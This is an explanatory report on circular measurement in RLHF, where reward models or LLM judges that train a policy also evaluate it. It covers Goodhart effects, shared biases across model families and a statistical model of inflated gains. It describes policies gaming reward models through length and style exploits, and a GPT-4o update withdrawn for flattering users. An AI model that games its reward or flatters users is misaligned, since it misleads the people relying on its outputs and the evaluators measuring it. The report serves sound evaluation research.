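# Circular measurement in RLHF: reward models that both train and evaluate policies

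## Reward models, gold reward models and how RLHF policies are compared

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of their answers. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt. A second model, the reward model, learns from these comparisons to score any answer, and developers then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. Researchers call the language model the policy. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that picks an action in each situation, and here the action is a response to a prompt.

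Researchers then need to check whether the new policy is better than the old one, or than a policy trained another way. Asking people is slow and expensive, so they usually score the policies with another model. Suppose a team trains two policies by different methods against one reward model, then scores both with a larger reward model from the same family and picks the higher scorer. That policy may be better, but if both reward models overrate answers with many headings, it may have scored higher only because it learned to write more headings.

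In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen policies to answer open-ended medical and scientific questions, with a language model judging each answer against a list of criteria. The judge marked each criterion true or false in some runs and rated it from 0 to 10 in others. A larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, then graded the finished policies. With GPT-OSS-20B as the training judge, the rating format did better in seven of eight comparisons. With Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, it did better in three of eight. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to GPT-OSS-20B being the more capable judge, and they may well be right. But GPT-OSS-20B is also from the same model family as the grader, which could also explain the difference, and these runs can't separate the two explanations. They call GPT-OSS-120B an external grader, which is accurate in the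 sense that it gave no reward during training.

Reward models trained on the same preference data can give very similar scores. *PoEM* (2026) compared the open reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B with five smaller models trained on the same data. A weighted sum of the five accounted for 87 percent of the variation in the larger model's scores among responses to the same prompt, compared with 55 percent for nine reward models from other groups. Some of that difference is probably due to model quality rather than shared training data, since the models from other groups that had published benchmark results were weaker.

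### From preference pairs to a trained policy

RLHF is older than today's language models. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces it to two groups that independently proposed preference-based reinforcement learning in 2011. The method was attractive because nobody had to write a formula for good behaviour, and people only had to compare attempts, which is much easier than demonstrating the right one.

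For language models, the process starts from a model that developers have already fine-tuned on example answers. This model writes two responses to each prompt, and an annotator picks the better one. The reward model is usually a language model too, with an extra output layer that produces a single number r(x, y) for a prompt x and a response y. To connect scores with choices, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons:

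P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻) = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A lead of one point corresponds to a 73 percent chance of winning the comparison, and a lead of two points to 88 percent. Training minimises the loss that follows from this formula, which Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give in its standard form:

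L = −E[log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))]

Here y⁺ is the response the annotator chose, y⁻ is the other one, and E is the average over all pairs. The loss on a pair is 0.13 if the chosen response scores two points higher than the other and 2.13 if it scores two points lower, so training adjusts the model most on pairs it ranks in the wrong order. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding ten points to every score would not change the loss. Raw scores from different reward models therefore have no common zero.

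The policy is then optimised. In one widely used family of algorithms, it writes several responses to a prompt, often eight, and the reward model scores them. The algorithm subtracts the group's average from each score, then makes the above-average responses more likely and the below-average ones less likely. Ono and colleagues argue that a scoring mistake does harm when it moves a response to the wrong side of that average, because the update then reinforces a response it should have suppressed.

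Left to itself this process can carry the policy a long way from where it began, so developers usually subtract a penalty and maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π is the policy in training, π₀ is the starting policy and β sets the strength of the penalty. KL divergence is the average, over the responses that π produces, of log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)). It is zero when the two policies are identical. At a KL of 10, a typical response is about 22,000 times likelier under the trained policy than under the starting one (e¹⁰, taking a geometric average).

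The penalised objective has an exact solution, which Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, use as the basis of a theory of what policies learn:

π_new(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

The formula exponentiates the reward divided by β, so it also magnifies any error in the reward. With β = 0.5, overrating a response by one point multiplies its weight by about 7.4. Real runs often use a much smaller β, such as 0.005 in Wang and colleagues' main experiments, and the formula then magnifies errors far more. In their training runs, however, the policy's response to a change in reward levelled off at about half of what the formula implies.

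Best-of-n sampling is a simpler way to optimise. The policy generates n responses, the reward model scores them, and the user keeps the one with the highest score. This leaves the policy's weights unchanged but shifts the output distribution by a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used values of n up to 60,000, which gives a KL of only about 10.

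The training reward model is the model whose scores developers are trying to raise, whichever method they use. Papers often call it the proxy because it stands in for true quality, so Goodhart's law applies: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Gao and colleagues describe several ways this can happen. For example, some responses score highly partly by luck, because the scores are noisy. The policy may also reach responses unlike anything in the reward model's training data, where an old regularity (such as longer answers being better) no longer holds. Overoptimisation means pushing the training reward past the point where true quality rises with it. Lambert gives an example from a released product in *Over-Optimization and RLHF’s Bad Reputation*. In April 2025 OpenAI shipped a GPT-4o update, trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, that had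 looked good on offline benchmarks but flattered users so heavily that the company withdrew it three days later. Not every error in the reward is harmful. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) proved for a simplified class of policies that wrong rewards for responses the policy hardly ever produces have almost no effect, and that underrating a mediocre response can even speed up progress.

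### LLM judges and rubrics

Many teams now replace the scalar reward model with an LLM judge, a language model prompted or tuned to assess responses in words. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained judges to read two short stories and output "A" or "B". Some judges wrote out their reasoning first. At each step of policy training, the current policy wrote two stories, the judge picked one, and the update made the chosen story more likely relative to the rejected one.

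Rubrics break the judgement into parts. Each prompt comes with its own criteria, each criterion k has a weight w_k, and the judge decides whether the response meets it. Zhang and colleagues write the reward as

r(x, y) = (sum of w_k over the criteria met) / (sum of the positive w_k)

For example, a medical question might have two criteria worth 5 and 3 points, and a third worth −2 for recommending an unsafe dose. A response that meets the first, misses the second and recommends the unsafe dose gets (5 − 2) / 8 = 0.375. A model still decides whether each criterion is met, even though the arithmetic looks more objective than a single overall score.

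These judges can be used equally well for training and testing, which is part of the difficulty. Lambert writes in *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation* that evaluation began using LLM judges as questions became more open-ended and as it imitated RLHF training. He also sees training and evaluation increasingly sharing the same environment code.

### Comparing two policies

The simplest way to compare two policies is to run both on the same prompts and compare their mean reward, the average of the evaluator's scores. Each reward model's zero point is arbitrary, so comparing gains across reward models requires putting their scores on a common scale first. Gao and colleagues shift each model's scores so that the starting policy averages zero, and rescale them.

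A win rate avoids the problem of scale. It is the share of prompts on which the evaluator prefers the policy's response to a baseline, such as a response from the starting policy, a rival policy or a human. It still depends on the evaluator. Ono and colleagues trained a small policy to summarise Reddit posts and compared its summaries with human ones. The same checkpoints won 60.0 percent of the time under the reward model used in their main experiments and 78.5 percent under GPT-4.1 Nano, but only 43.7 percent under Gemma-3-27B-it. To rank many policies or checkpoints, researchers often convert pairwise wins into Elo ratings, as in chess, which also depend on the evaluator. Raychev and colleagues fit a separate set of ratings for each judge and warn against reading them as one scale.

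Both measures leave out how far each policy has moved from the initial policy, which KL divergence measures. A policy trained for longer will usually have a higher training reward and a higher KL divergence, so its method may look better when the policy has only been optimised more. Plotting score against KL lets a reader compare policies at the same KL. In the summarisation runs of Ono and colleagues, the standard algorithm finished with a win rate of 21.0 percent, against 60.0 percent for their own method, but it had reached 55.8 percent earlier in training. Most of the final gap comes from the standard algorithm's decline after that point.

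Comparing policies at equal KL is fair only for similar methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needs far more KL than best-of-n to get the same improvement, and they advise against using KL to compare how much different algorithms have optimised. A policy can also drift in ways unrelated to reward, which raises KL without changing either reward model's score.

### Gold reward models and their three jobs

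All of these comparisons need an evaluator, and using people, the natural choice, would require a large number of judgements. Measuring a win rate near 50 percent to within two points either way, at 95 percent confidence, takes about 2,400 comparisons for one checkpoint. Raychev and colleagues ran a follow-up check with only 80 comparisons, using a model as the judge, and got a win rate of 52.5 percent. The interval ran from 41.7 to 63.1 percent, too wide to show which side was better. Gao and colleagues wanted whole curves for reward models of many sizes, with small differences between them.

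They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers and called it the "gold standard". It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. On those labels they trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies against the small models and scored the results with the large one. The large model's score first rose and then fell, while the training reward from the small models kept rising. The proxy-gold gap is the difference between the gains in the two scores, measured on a common scale. Wang and colleagues, who use the average of two Skywork-Reward-V2 models as gold, call the gap between the two scores "rent".

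A gold reward model can label the preference pairs from which the training reward model learns, reward the policy directly, and score the finished policy. Papers do not always distinguish these uses. Gao and colleagues used their gold model for labelling and scoring, but never to give reward. Raychev and colleagues did the same, with a tuned Qwen3-32B as the gold model and smaller Qwen3 judges giving the reward.

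The word "gold" describes a reward model's role and does not guarantee its quality. Wang and colleagues take their ground truth from the Skywork-Reward-V2 line, and *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for post-training a language model, uses the same line for its training reward. Production systems can have more roles. *Training Agents to Evolve with Their Harness* (2026), a report on a digital shopping host, lists five that "must not be conflated", including the teacher that writes example answers, the judge that gives reward and the panel that does the final scoring. Even there, one model is both the teacher and a member of the three-model panel, although its vote alone cannot decide the result.

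### When a gold score becomes circular

In a synthetic experiment, it is legitimate to use the same model for labels and scores. Gao and colleagues studied how well a policy satisfies a labeller's real preferences when it is optimised against a learned copy of them. The gold model was the labeller, so its scores were correct by definition and contained no errors for the policy to exploit. The same holds for any study that compares methods for staying close to a known target.

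The result can mislead when it is read as a claim about people. Suppose the gold model favours bulleted lists and people do not. It labels responses with lists as preferred, the training reward model learns to reward lists, the policy learns to write them, and the gold model scores the policy highly for them. Each step works as designed, but part of the reported gain is one that no human reader would notice or want. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up leaves out the mismatch between labels and what people intend.

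Raychev and colleagues are equally careful, and their data justify the caution. Their gold judge agreed with Reddit voters on 79 percent of held-out pairs of human-written stories, but this doesn't show how well it judges stories written by a policy. They found that 94 percent of the stories from one of their highly rated policies opened with the same line.

*MedAD-R1* (2026), a paper on detecting anomalies in medical images, uses the phrase "circular evaluation" for a reported improvement that partly reflects the policy "having learned to satisfy its own judge". This report uses a slightly wider definition. A measurement is circular when the evaluator is the training reward model, or makes the same mistakes on the same responses, so that errors exploited in training are counted as progress. The more of these shared errors there are, the more circular the measurement is. The evaluator may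 share errors with the reward model because it supplied the training labels, or only because both come from the same model family, meaning models built on the same pretrained base or line of bases. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) treats belonging to the same family as a confound in its own right. It trained a Qwen policy with a Qwen judge, so it used Claude Opus 4.7 for the main grading.

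Testing a policy on new prompts does not remove the circularity if the same judge scores them. In *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026), the judge that gave the training reward also scored examples kept out of training, and the scores rose on both. This is good evidence against overfitting, where a model memorises its training prompts, but not against overoptimisation, because a policy that has learned to exploit a judge's errors will also score well on new prompts. The paper acknowledges that it has no independent check of the judge against people or other judges. Such a check requires a held-out evaluator, which is a judge, reward model, group of people or exact test that had no part in training or choosing the policy.

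A gold reward model stops being an independent measure once someone optimises against it, whether by training on its score or by using it to select settings. A policy trained directly on the gold score provides a useful ceiling in a synthetic experiment, but its high score is no longer independent evidence of quality. Ono and colleagues chose each method's settings by its gold win rate on the evaluation prompts. For their own method on the small summarisation policy, they tried six values of one parameter, got win rates from 20.3 to 60.0 percent, and reported the best. Every method got some tuning of this sort, so the ranking may well be the same without it. But a team without a gold model could not have chosen the setting this way, and its win rate might have fallen anywhere in that range.

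## Tracing what the evaluator shares with the training signal

Listing the errors that an evaluator shares with a reward model is hard because it requires knowing which scores are wrong. Shared models and datasets are easier to find, since papers usually name them, if only in an appendix. The first step in checking a policy comparison is to list every model, dataset and prompt behind the reward, do the same for the evaluation, and mark what appears on both lists.

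Both lists should include the models that produce the scores and what went into them. For a reward model, that means the pretrained base, the preference pairs, and the person or model that chose the preferred response in each pair. For an LLM judge, it means the base model, the prompt and any rubric. The reward list should also include the policy, the data used to fine-tune it before RLHF, and the scores developers used to pick the final checkpoint.

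Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) warned early about such overlaps in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Researchers often test a reward model by training a policy on it and asking people to rate the results. Human approval is then both the training signal and the test, so "training and evaluation failures will be correlated". The warning still applies when the held-out evaluators are people. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which people missed over half of the critical errors in model-written summaries, even with no time limit. New raters will often miss the same errors that the labellers missed.

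Research habits make the overlaps easier to overlook. *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) argues that reward models and evaluation metrics are one subject studied separately, since both try to give a text a score that matches human judgement. In a sample of up to 300 papers per field per year from 2021 to 2025, fewer than 10 percent of citations were between the two fields. Gehrmann also notes that researchers use metrics to generate training data for reward models but pay little attention to which ones. Gehrmann wants the fields to share methods but keep their models separate because of Goodhart's law.

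### What "same family" can mean

When a paper reports using an evaluator from a different model family, the reader still needs to know which of the models used in training it differs from. The evaluator can be related to several parts of the training process, and each relation leads to different shared errors.

If the same reward model is used for training and evaluation, both are subject to all of its errors, including flukes such as a high score for a meaningless phrase. Two separate reward models trained on the same preference pairs share the mistakes and gaps in those pairs. Two built on the same pretrained base can share tendencies from before preference training.

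The evaluator may instead have supplied the preference labels. The reward model then learns the evaluator's consistent preferences, such as one for lists, and the evaluator will not detect when the policy exploits them. The evaluator can still catch mistakes the reward model made while learning from the labels. This is why the gold score in Gao and colleagues' experiments eventually fell, even though the gold model had labelled the training data.

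A judge can also come from the same model family as the policy. Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) found in *AlpacaFarm* that LLM annotators favoured outputs from their own underlying model. A policy can benefit from this bias before any RLHF. The advantage should largely cancel when both policies start from the same model, but not when a Qwen judge compares a Qwen policy with a Llama policy.

Fine-tuning data can also make a policy resemble its judge, even when the two don't share a base model. A Llama policy trained on GPT-4's answers will write somewhat like GPT-4, and a GPT-4 judge may score it higher for that.

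A shared rubric or prompt can mislead two judges that have nothing else in common. If a medical rubric has no criterion about drug interactions, neither the training judge nor the final grader will penalize an answer that omits a dangerous one. The policy can stop mentioning interactions without losing reward, and the evaluation will not show the omission.

Researchers may also use the evaluator to choose the checkpoint or settings they report. The chosen checkpoint then wins partly because it scored well by chance with that evaluator on those prompts. Choosing on separate prompts removes this chance advantage, but the evaluator's biases still affect the choice.

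### What reward models inherit from their base

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether preference training erases the differences between base models. It examined ten leading open reward models, six built on Llama and four on Gemma. Each model scored single words as answers to 54 versions of a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", half of which asked about the worst thing instead. The words came from dictionaries that psychologists use to measure agency (success, freedom, ability) and communion (love, family, friendship).

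For the greatest thing, the Llama reward models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma models did, and the Gemma models ranked communion words higher. For the worst thing, the pattern reversed. The differences were medium-sized, about 0.4 standard deviations. On average, the ten top-scoring words for the Gemma models included five communion words and no agency words, while those for the Llama models included 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

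These ten models also differed in their preference data and training methods, so Christian and colleagues trained their own from Llama 3.2 3B Instruct and the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, using the same preference pairs and training settings for both. With about 77,000 pairs, the gap between the two narrowed over the first four checkpoints, then stopped shrinking about a third of the way through training. In runs on a second dataset, the gap shrank with more data, and reducing it substantially took about 100,000 pairs. In an exploratory run with Qwen2.5-3B, the gap from Llama persisted even at 106,000 pairs, the largest amount tried. Christian and colleagues found the same split between agency and communion in the probabilities that the pretrained Llama and Gemma models give these words, before any preference training.

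Two reward models built on the same base model may therefore share a bias even if their preference data do not overlap. Using a different base for the evaluator gives it some independence, even when the preference data stay the same. It is less clear how much this matters for comparing policies, because one-word answers about values are very different from typical responses, and Christian and colleagues did not train policies against these reward models to measure how much of the bias would transfer.

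### AlpacaFarm

AlpacaFarm is a simulator for developing RLHF methods cheaply. Dubois and colleagues replaced human labellers with 13 LLM annotators: five based on GPT-4, four on ChatGPT and four on Davinci003, an older OpenAI model. They trained a LLaMA 7B reward model on the annotators' choices between pairs of responses, then trained policies against it. The same 13 annotators then judged the policies. The only difference was that the simulator randomly flipped 25 percent of the training labels to imitate human inconsistency.

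Davinci003 had also written the demonstrations in the Alpaca dataset, which Dubois and colleagues used to fine-tune the starting policy, and it supplied the baseline answers that every policy was compared with. The 13 annotators' choices clustered by underlying model, so prompting GPT-4 in several ways did not produce several independent judges.

The overlap between labels and evaluation was deliberate because Dubois and colleagues wanted to predict which training methods would work best with human feedback. To check the simulator's predictions, they also trained four of the methods on human labels and had people judge the results. The four ranked in the same order as in the simulator, which is good evidence that it can rank methods, at least for policies of this size and fairly simple instructions.

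It is much weaker evidence about how good any particular policy is. With simulated annotators as judges, reinforcement learning in the simulator raised the win rate from 36.7 to 46.8 percent. With human judges, the starting policy had a win rate of 44 percent and the best policy from the simulator had 43 percent. Each figure has a standard error of just under two points, based on 805 test instructions. The flipped labels may explain why the policy was weak, since a policy trained on consistent GPT-4 labels reached 50 percent with human judges, but they do not explain why the win rate rose ten points with simulated annotators and not with people. Human choices are noisier than the simulated ones, which would shrink a real gain, but probably not to zero. A likely explanation is that the policy learned preferences of the simulated annotators that people do not share.

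The human side of the experiment had overlaps too. The same pool of crowdworkers labelled the training pairs and judged the policies, an overlap that Casper and colleagues warn about. The team also dropped a worker who agreed with GPT-4 only about half the time. Random clicking would produce the same agreement rate, so dropping the worker probably improved the data, but it also meant that GPT-4's judgments had a small influence on the selection of human judges.

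### GPT-OSS judges and graders

In the rubric experiments of Zhang and colleagues, the final grader, GPT-OSS-120B, is from the same model family as GPT-OSS-20B, the training judge in one set of runs. The judge in the other set, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, is unrelated to the grader but is from the same family as the Qwen policies.

The rubrics also overlap, since two of the four test sets come from the same rubric collections as the training prompts. The other two, HealthBench and ResearchQA, have their own rubrics, which allows a rough check. With GPT-OSS-20B as the training judge, rating each criterion from 0 to 10 beat true-or-false verdicts by an average of 0.6 points out of 100 on the test sets with related rubrics, and by 1.6 points on the other two. Shared rubrics therefore do not seem to explain the advantage of ratings, though the model-family link still could.

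Other experiments in the paper suggest that the family link is not decisive. A judge guided a fixed policy by scoring its partial answers and keeping the most promising ones, and GPT-OSS-120B again graded the results. Qwen3-30B-A3B was the better guide in all twelve comparisons with GPT-OSS-20B, even though GPT-OSS-20B is from the grader's model family. Any advantage GPT-OSS-20B got from that link was too small to offset the Qwen model's strengths as a guide.

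The grader also helped assess the training judges. Zhang and colleagues measured the judges' accuracy against the majority vote of GPT-OSS-120B, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2. A training judge could therefore score well partly by making the same mistakes as the model that later graded the policies.

An appendix repeats the comparisons with a larger policy, and the overlap between the training signal and the evaluator is greater there. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is both the starting policy and the judge used to train it. Each reported result is the highest score across the validation checkpoints, so the same score is used to select the checkpoint and to report its performance.

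### GPT-4 labels and GPT-4 judges

UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset from 2023, contains GPT-4's ratings of four responses to each of about 64,000 prompts. Hugging Face used it to train Zephyr-7B, a well-known open chat model. It first fine-tuned Mistral-7B on dialogues written by ChatGPT, then trained the resulting model on UltraFeedback with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It measured chat quality with MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, two benchmarks that used GPT-4 as the judge.

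Zephyr's training and evaluation are linked through GPT-4, whose preferences shape both the training labels and the final judgments. GPT-4 also wrote some of the responses in UltraFeedback, so the policy may have picked up some of its style. Checking only for a shared reward model would miss these links, because Zephyr had no reward model. The policy and the judge do not share a base model either.

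Comparing two methods that both train on UltraFeedback reduces this problem, since both learn from the same labels. But the method that fits GPT-4's preferences more closely will still do better with a GPT-4 judge, whether or not its answers are more useful to people.

### Skywork-Reward-V2

The Skywork-Reward-V2 models appeared in the previous section as a source of both ground truth and training reward. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2025) describes how the training data for this series of eight reward models was built. A gold reward model helped prepare the data, but mostly as a filter.

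Liu and colleagues first assembled about a million preference pairs over eight rounds. People checked some of the labels, using search engines and other LLMs where needed, and a group of LLMs labelled other pairs after seeing similar human-labelled examples. Liu and colleagues then trained the gold reward model on only the human-verified pairs and applied it to a much larger pool of public preference data. They kept a pair if its existing label agreed with the gold model and with either the LLM judges or the best reward model so far. This filter supplied about 5 million of the 26 million pairs in the final set. They also trained one experimental model, the 40M version, on rejected pairs with their labels reversed, in addition to the other data.

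Because the gold model filtered the 26 million pairs rather than labelling them, it could not introduce a wrong label. But it could keep a wrong label that matched its own mistake and reject a correct label that contradicted it. The surviving pairs are therefore biased towards the gold model's preferences, and any evaluator trained on the same human-verified pairs as the gold model may share that bias.

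Reward models from different families aren't necessarily independent. Some models in the series use Llama as their base and others use Qwen3, so a team could train a policy with a Qwen3 version, evaluate it with a Llama version and truthfully report that the two reward models come from different families, even though both learned from the same preference data. The problem isn't limited to this series. Liu and colleagues found that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, used the same base, directly or indirectly, or very similar training data.

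### A table for any paper

Evaluators can make the same mistakes even when the lists show no connection. Gehrmann asked several LLMs whether summaries were supported by their source articles, and their answers matched the human labels 70 to 74 percent of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, which come from different companies, agreed with each other 89 percent of the time. Two judges with that accuracy would agree only about 60 percent of the time if their errors were independent. Some of the shared errors are probably mistakes in the human labels, since human raters agreed with each other only 73 percent of the time. Still, finding no overlap in the lists reduces the suspicion of shared errors but doesn't prove that the evaluators are independent.

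The table has one row for each relation, with AlpacaFarm as a worked example and a blank column for another paper. If a paper does not give the information, the entry should be "not stated" rather than "no".

| What might the evaluator share or influence? | Errors it can carry over | AlpacaFarm | Paper being checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training reward model: same model, base or preference data | Flukes, inherited biases, mistakes in the data | Different base; the evaluators labelled its data | |
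| Source or filter of the preference labels | Consistent tastes | Same 13 annotators, with 25 percent of training labels flipped | |
| Policy's starting model | Preference for its own style | No: LLaMA 7B | |
| Policy's fine-tuning data | Preference for a style the policy has copied | Yes: Davinci003 wrote the demonstrations | |
| Rubric or judging prompt | Missing criteria, loopholes in the wording | Yes: same annotator prompts | |
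| Choice of checkpoint or settings | Luck on the test prompts, the evaluator's tastes | Yes: tuning used simulated preferences | |

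## Calculating how shared errors inflate a measured gain

Readers can't tell from a list of overlaps whether a reported gain of two points is really 1.9 points or only one. A small statistical model relates the inflation to the size of the two reward models' errors and how strongly those errors are correlated. Both are hard to measure, so the statistical model is better for understanding inflation than for correcting published numbers.

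### Deriving the formula

Take many responses from one policy to the same prompt. Each has a true quality q. The training reward model scores it q + t, where t is that model's error, and the evaluator scores it q + e. Assume that q, t and e are jointly Gaussian, each with an average of zero, and that neither error is related to quality. The two errors may be related to each other, with correlation r. (In this section r is a correlation, not a reward.)

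Now select responses with high training scores, for example by best-of-n, and suppose the selected ones score G points above average. When variables are jointly Gaussian, selecting on one of them raises the average of any other in proportion to their covariance. The rise in quality is therefore

true gain = G · var(q) / (var(q) + var(t))

The evaluator's error rises as well, because it is correlated with t:

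rise in e = G · r · sd(t) · sd(e) / (var(q) + var(t))

The evaluator reports the sum of the two. Dividing that sum by the true gain removes G and the shared denominator:

measured gain / true gain = 1 + r · sd(t) · sd(e) / var(q)

If r is zero, the ratio is 1 however noisy the evaluator is. A noisy independent evaluator needs more responses to give a precise answer, but it doesn't systematically overstate the gain. *Goodhart Taxonomy* (Garrabrant, 2017) recommends optimising one measure and then estimating the true value with a second measure whose errors are independent of the first's. If r is negative, the evaluator understates the gain.

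The ratio doesn't depend on G, so in this model light and heavy selection inflate the gain by the same factor. The same ratio holds for the exact solution of the penalised RLHF objective. With Gaussian scores and a penalty of strength β, that solution raises average quality by var(q)/β and the evaluator's average score by (var(q) + r · sd(t) · sd(e))/β, so β cancels when one is divided by the other.

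The correlation r is between the two models' errors, not their scores. Scores agree partly because both models track quality. If quality and both errors each have a variance of 1, the scores of two models with unrelated errors still correlate at 0.5, and an error correlation of 0.6 raises this to 0.8. A team cannot calculate r from the scores without some outside measure of quality. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that judges' scores alone are not enough to distinguish real quality from an error that all the judges share.

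### Best-of-16 with equal variances

Suppose quality and both errors have a variance of 1, and the training reward model selects the highest-scoring of 16 responses. The largest of 16 draws from a standard Gaussian is 1.766 on average. The training score is the sum of quality and training error, so its variance is 2 and its standard deviation is 1.414. The selected response therefore scores on average 1.766 × 1.414 = 2.50 points above the mean. Half of that is quality and half is training error, so the true gain and the exploited error (the average of t among the selected responses) are both 1.25.

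The gain that the evaluator measures for these winners depends on r. With r = 0 it measures 1.25, which is the true gain. With r = 0.6 it measures 2.00. With r = 1 the evaluator gives every response the same score as the training reward model, and it measures 2.50, twice the true gain.

Equal variances are a plausible assumption. They imply that the reward model orders a random pair of responses correctly 75 percent of the time. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) examined overoptimisation in reward models that agreed with their gold model on roughly 70 to 80 percent of pairs. The inflation shrinks quickly as the models become more accurate. If both errors had half the standard deviation, an r of 0.6 would inflate the gain by 15 percent rather than 60.

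### Regressional and extremal Goodhart

The lost half of the training gain is an example of regressional Goodhart, which Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) describe in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*: selecting on an imperfect measure also selects for its noise. They consider this unavoidable because no measure is exact. It is the mildest form of Goodhart's law. In the best-of-16 example, each extra point of training score still adds half a point of expected quality, so the response with the highest score still has the highest expected quality.

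Gao and colleagues derived the same split between quality and noise and saw that it could not explain their results. If regressional Goodhart were the only effect, the gold score would always rise with the training score, but in their experiments it eventually fell. They attributed most of the fall to extremal Goodhart.

In extremal Goodhart, selection moves responses into a region where the old relationship between score and quality no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two ways this can happen. The measure may rest on a simplified relationship that fits ordinary cases well but extreme cases badly, or the relationship itself may change, as when wind too strong for a gauge makes it read too low. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. It describes the extremal form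 as harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply as optimisation increases.

Shared errors about answer length can inflate a measured gain. Gao and colleagues observed optimised policies writing very long answers where people would have preferred short ones. Suppose adding L hundred words to an answer changes its quality by L − L²/4 points, and the preference data contain only answers with up to 100 extra words. In that range, a straight line of 0.75 points per hundred words is off by at most 0.07 points, so a reward model could easily learn it. A separate evaluator trained on similar data could learn the same line.

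| Extra words | True gain | Gain according to both models |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 200 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| 400 | 0.00 | 3.00 |

The formula requires the errors on responses that the trained policy writes, and those responses don't exist before training. A team that checked both models on ordinary answers would find tiny errors and predict almost no inflation, even though the whole measured gain is false at 400 extra words.

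In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) produced a failure of this general kind without training a policy. They generated 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems and used a reward model called Tulu to pick the best of n answers. When Tulu was given both the question and the answer, accuracy did not clearly decline as n grew. When it was given only the answer, accuracy peaked at n = 4 and had fallen by six percentage points at n = 256. In the answer-only condition, the top 1 percent of answers by score were worse than the average answer to the same problem.

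### Comparing two policies

Most readers want to know which of two policies is better, and for that the absolute size of the inflation matters less than the difference in inflation between them. The model gives a simple expression for each policy:

measured gain = true gain + s · exploited error, where s = r · sd(e) / sd(t)

Here s is the share of the training reward model's error that the evaluator repeats. When the two errors are equally large, s equals r. This form holds whether or not quality is Gaussian, as long as the evaluator repeats the same share of errors of every size and the rest of the evaluator's error is unrelated to the selection.

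If both policies exploit the same errors equally, the extra term is the same for both and cancels when one measured gain is subtracted from the other. An evaluator with many shared errors can then rank the two policies correctly and measure the difference between their gains accurately, even though it overstates both gains.

If the policies exploited errors to different degrees, the ranking can reverse. Suppose policy A has a true gain of 1.0 and an exploited error of 1.0, while policy B has a true gain of 1.2 and an exploited error of 0.4. B is better, but the evaluator measures 1.0 + s for A and 1.2 + 0.4s for B, so it ranks A first whenever 0.6s is greater than 0.2, or when it shares more than a third of the error. The training reward model, with s = 1, scores A at 2.0 and B at 1.6. An evaluator with s = 0.6 scores them at 1.60 and 1.44, which shrinks A's lead but still ranks the worse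 policy first. A team could easily take the agreement between the two as confirmation that A is better.

Whether a real comparison looks like this depends on why the policies differ. They often differ in how much they were optimised. In the Gaussian model, choosing the best of 64 responses instead of 16 raises the true gain from 1.25 to 1.66, and with r = 0.6 it raises the measured gain from 2.00 to 2.65. The evaluator overstates the improvement but ranks the policies correctly. Once overoptimisation sets in, though, the policy trained for longer can be worse and still score higher.

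Policies trained with different reward models are harder to compare. Suppose one team selects the best of 16 with the reward model from the earlier example, whose error has a standard deviation of 1, and another team uses a reward model from an unrelated family, whose error has a standard deviation of 0.8. The true gain is 1.25 for the first team and 1.38 for the second. If the evaluator's errors are independent of the second reward model's, it measures the second team's gain correctly. But it will still rank the first team's policy higher if its errors have a correlation of just over 0.10 with the first reward model's. So when someone compares policies to decide which reward model is better to train on, even a weak correlation between the evaluator's errors and one candidate's can determine which candidate appears better.

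Even with a single reward model, the training method can change which errors a policy exploits. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports an experiment with GRPO, a widely used group-average algorithm. A length penalty made responses shorter, as intended, but the policy became overconfident. Its accuracy held up on multiple-choice questions but fell on free-form ones. If a team compared policies trained with and without such a penalty, an evaluator that rewards length would favour the unpenalised policy, and one that rewards a confident tone would favour the penalised one. Both evaluators might have the same overall error correlation with the reward model, so a single value of r or s would not reveal the difference.

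### Fixed and growing premiums

So far, the evaluator's unearned points, or premium, have come from optimisation. A judge that favours its own model family gives a premium before any training. These two kinds of premium affect different comparisons.

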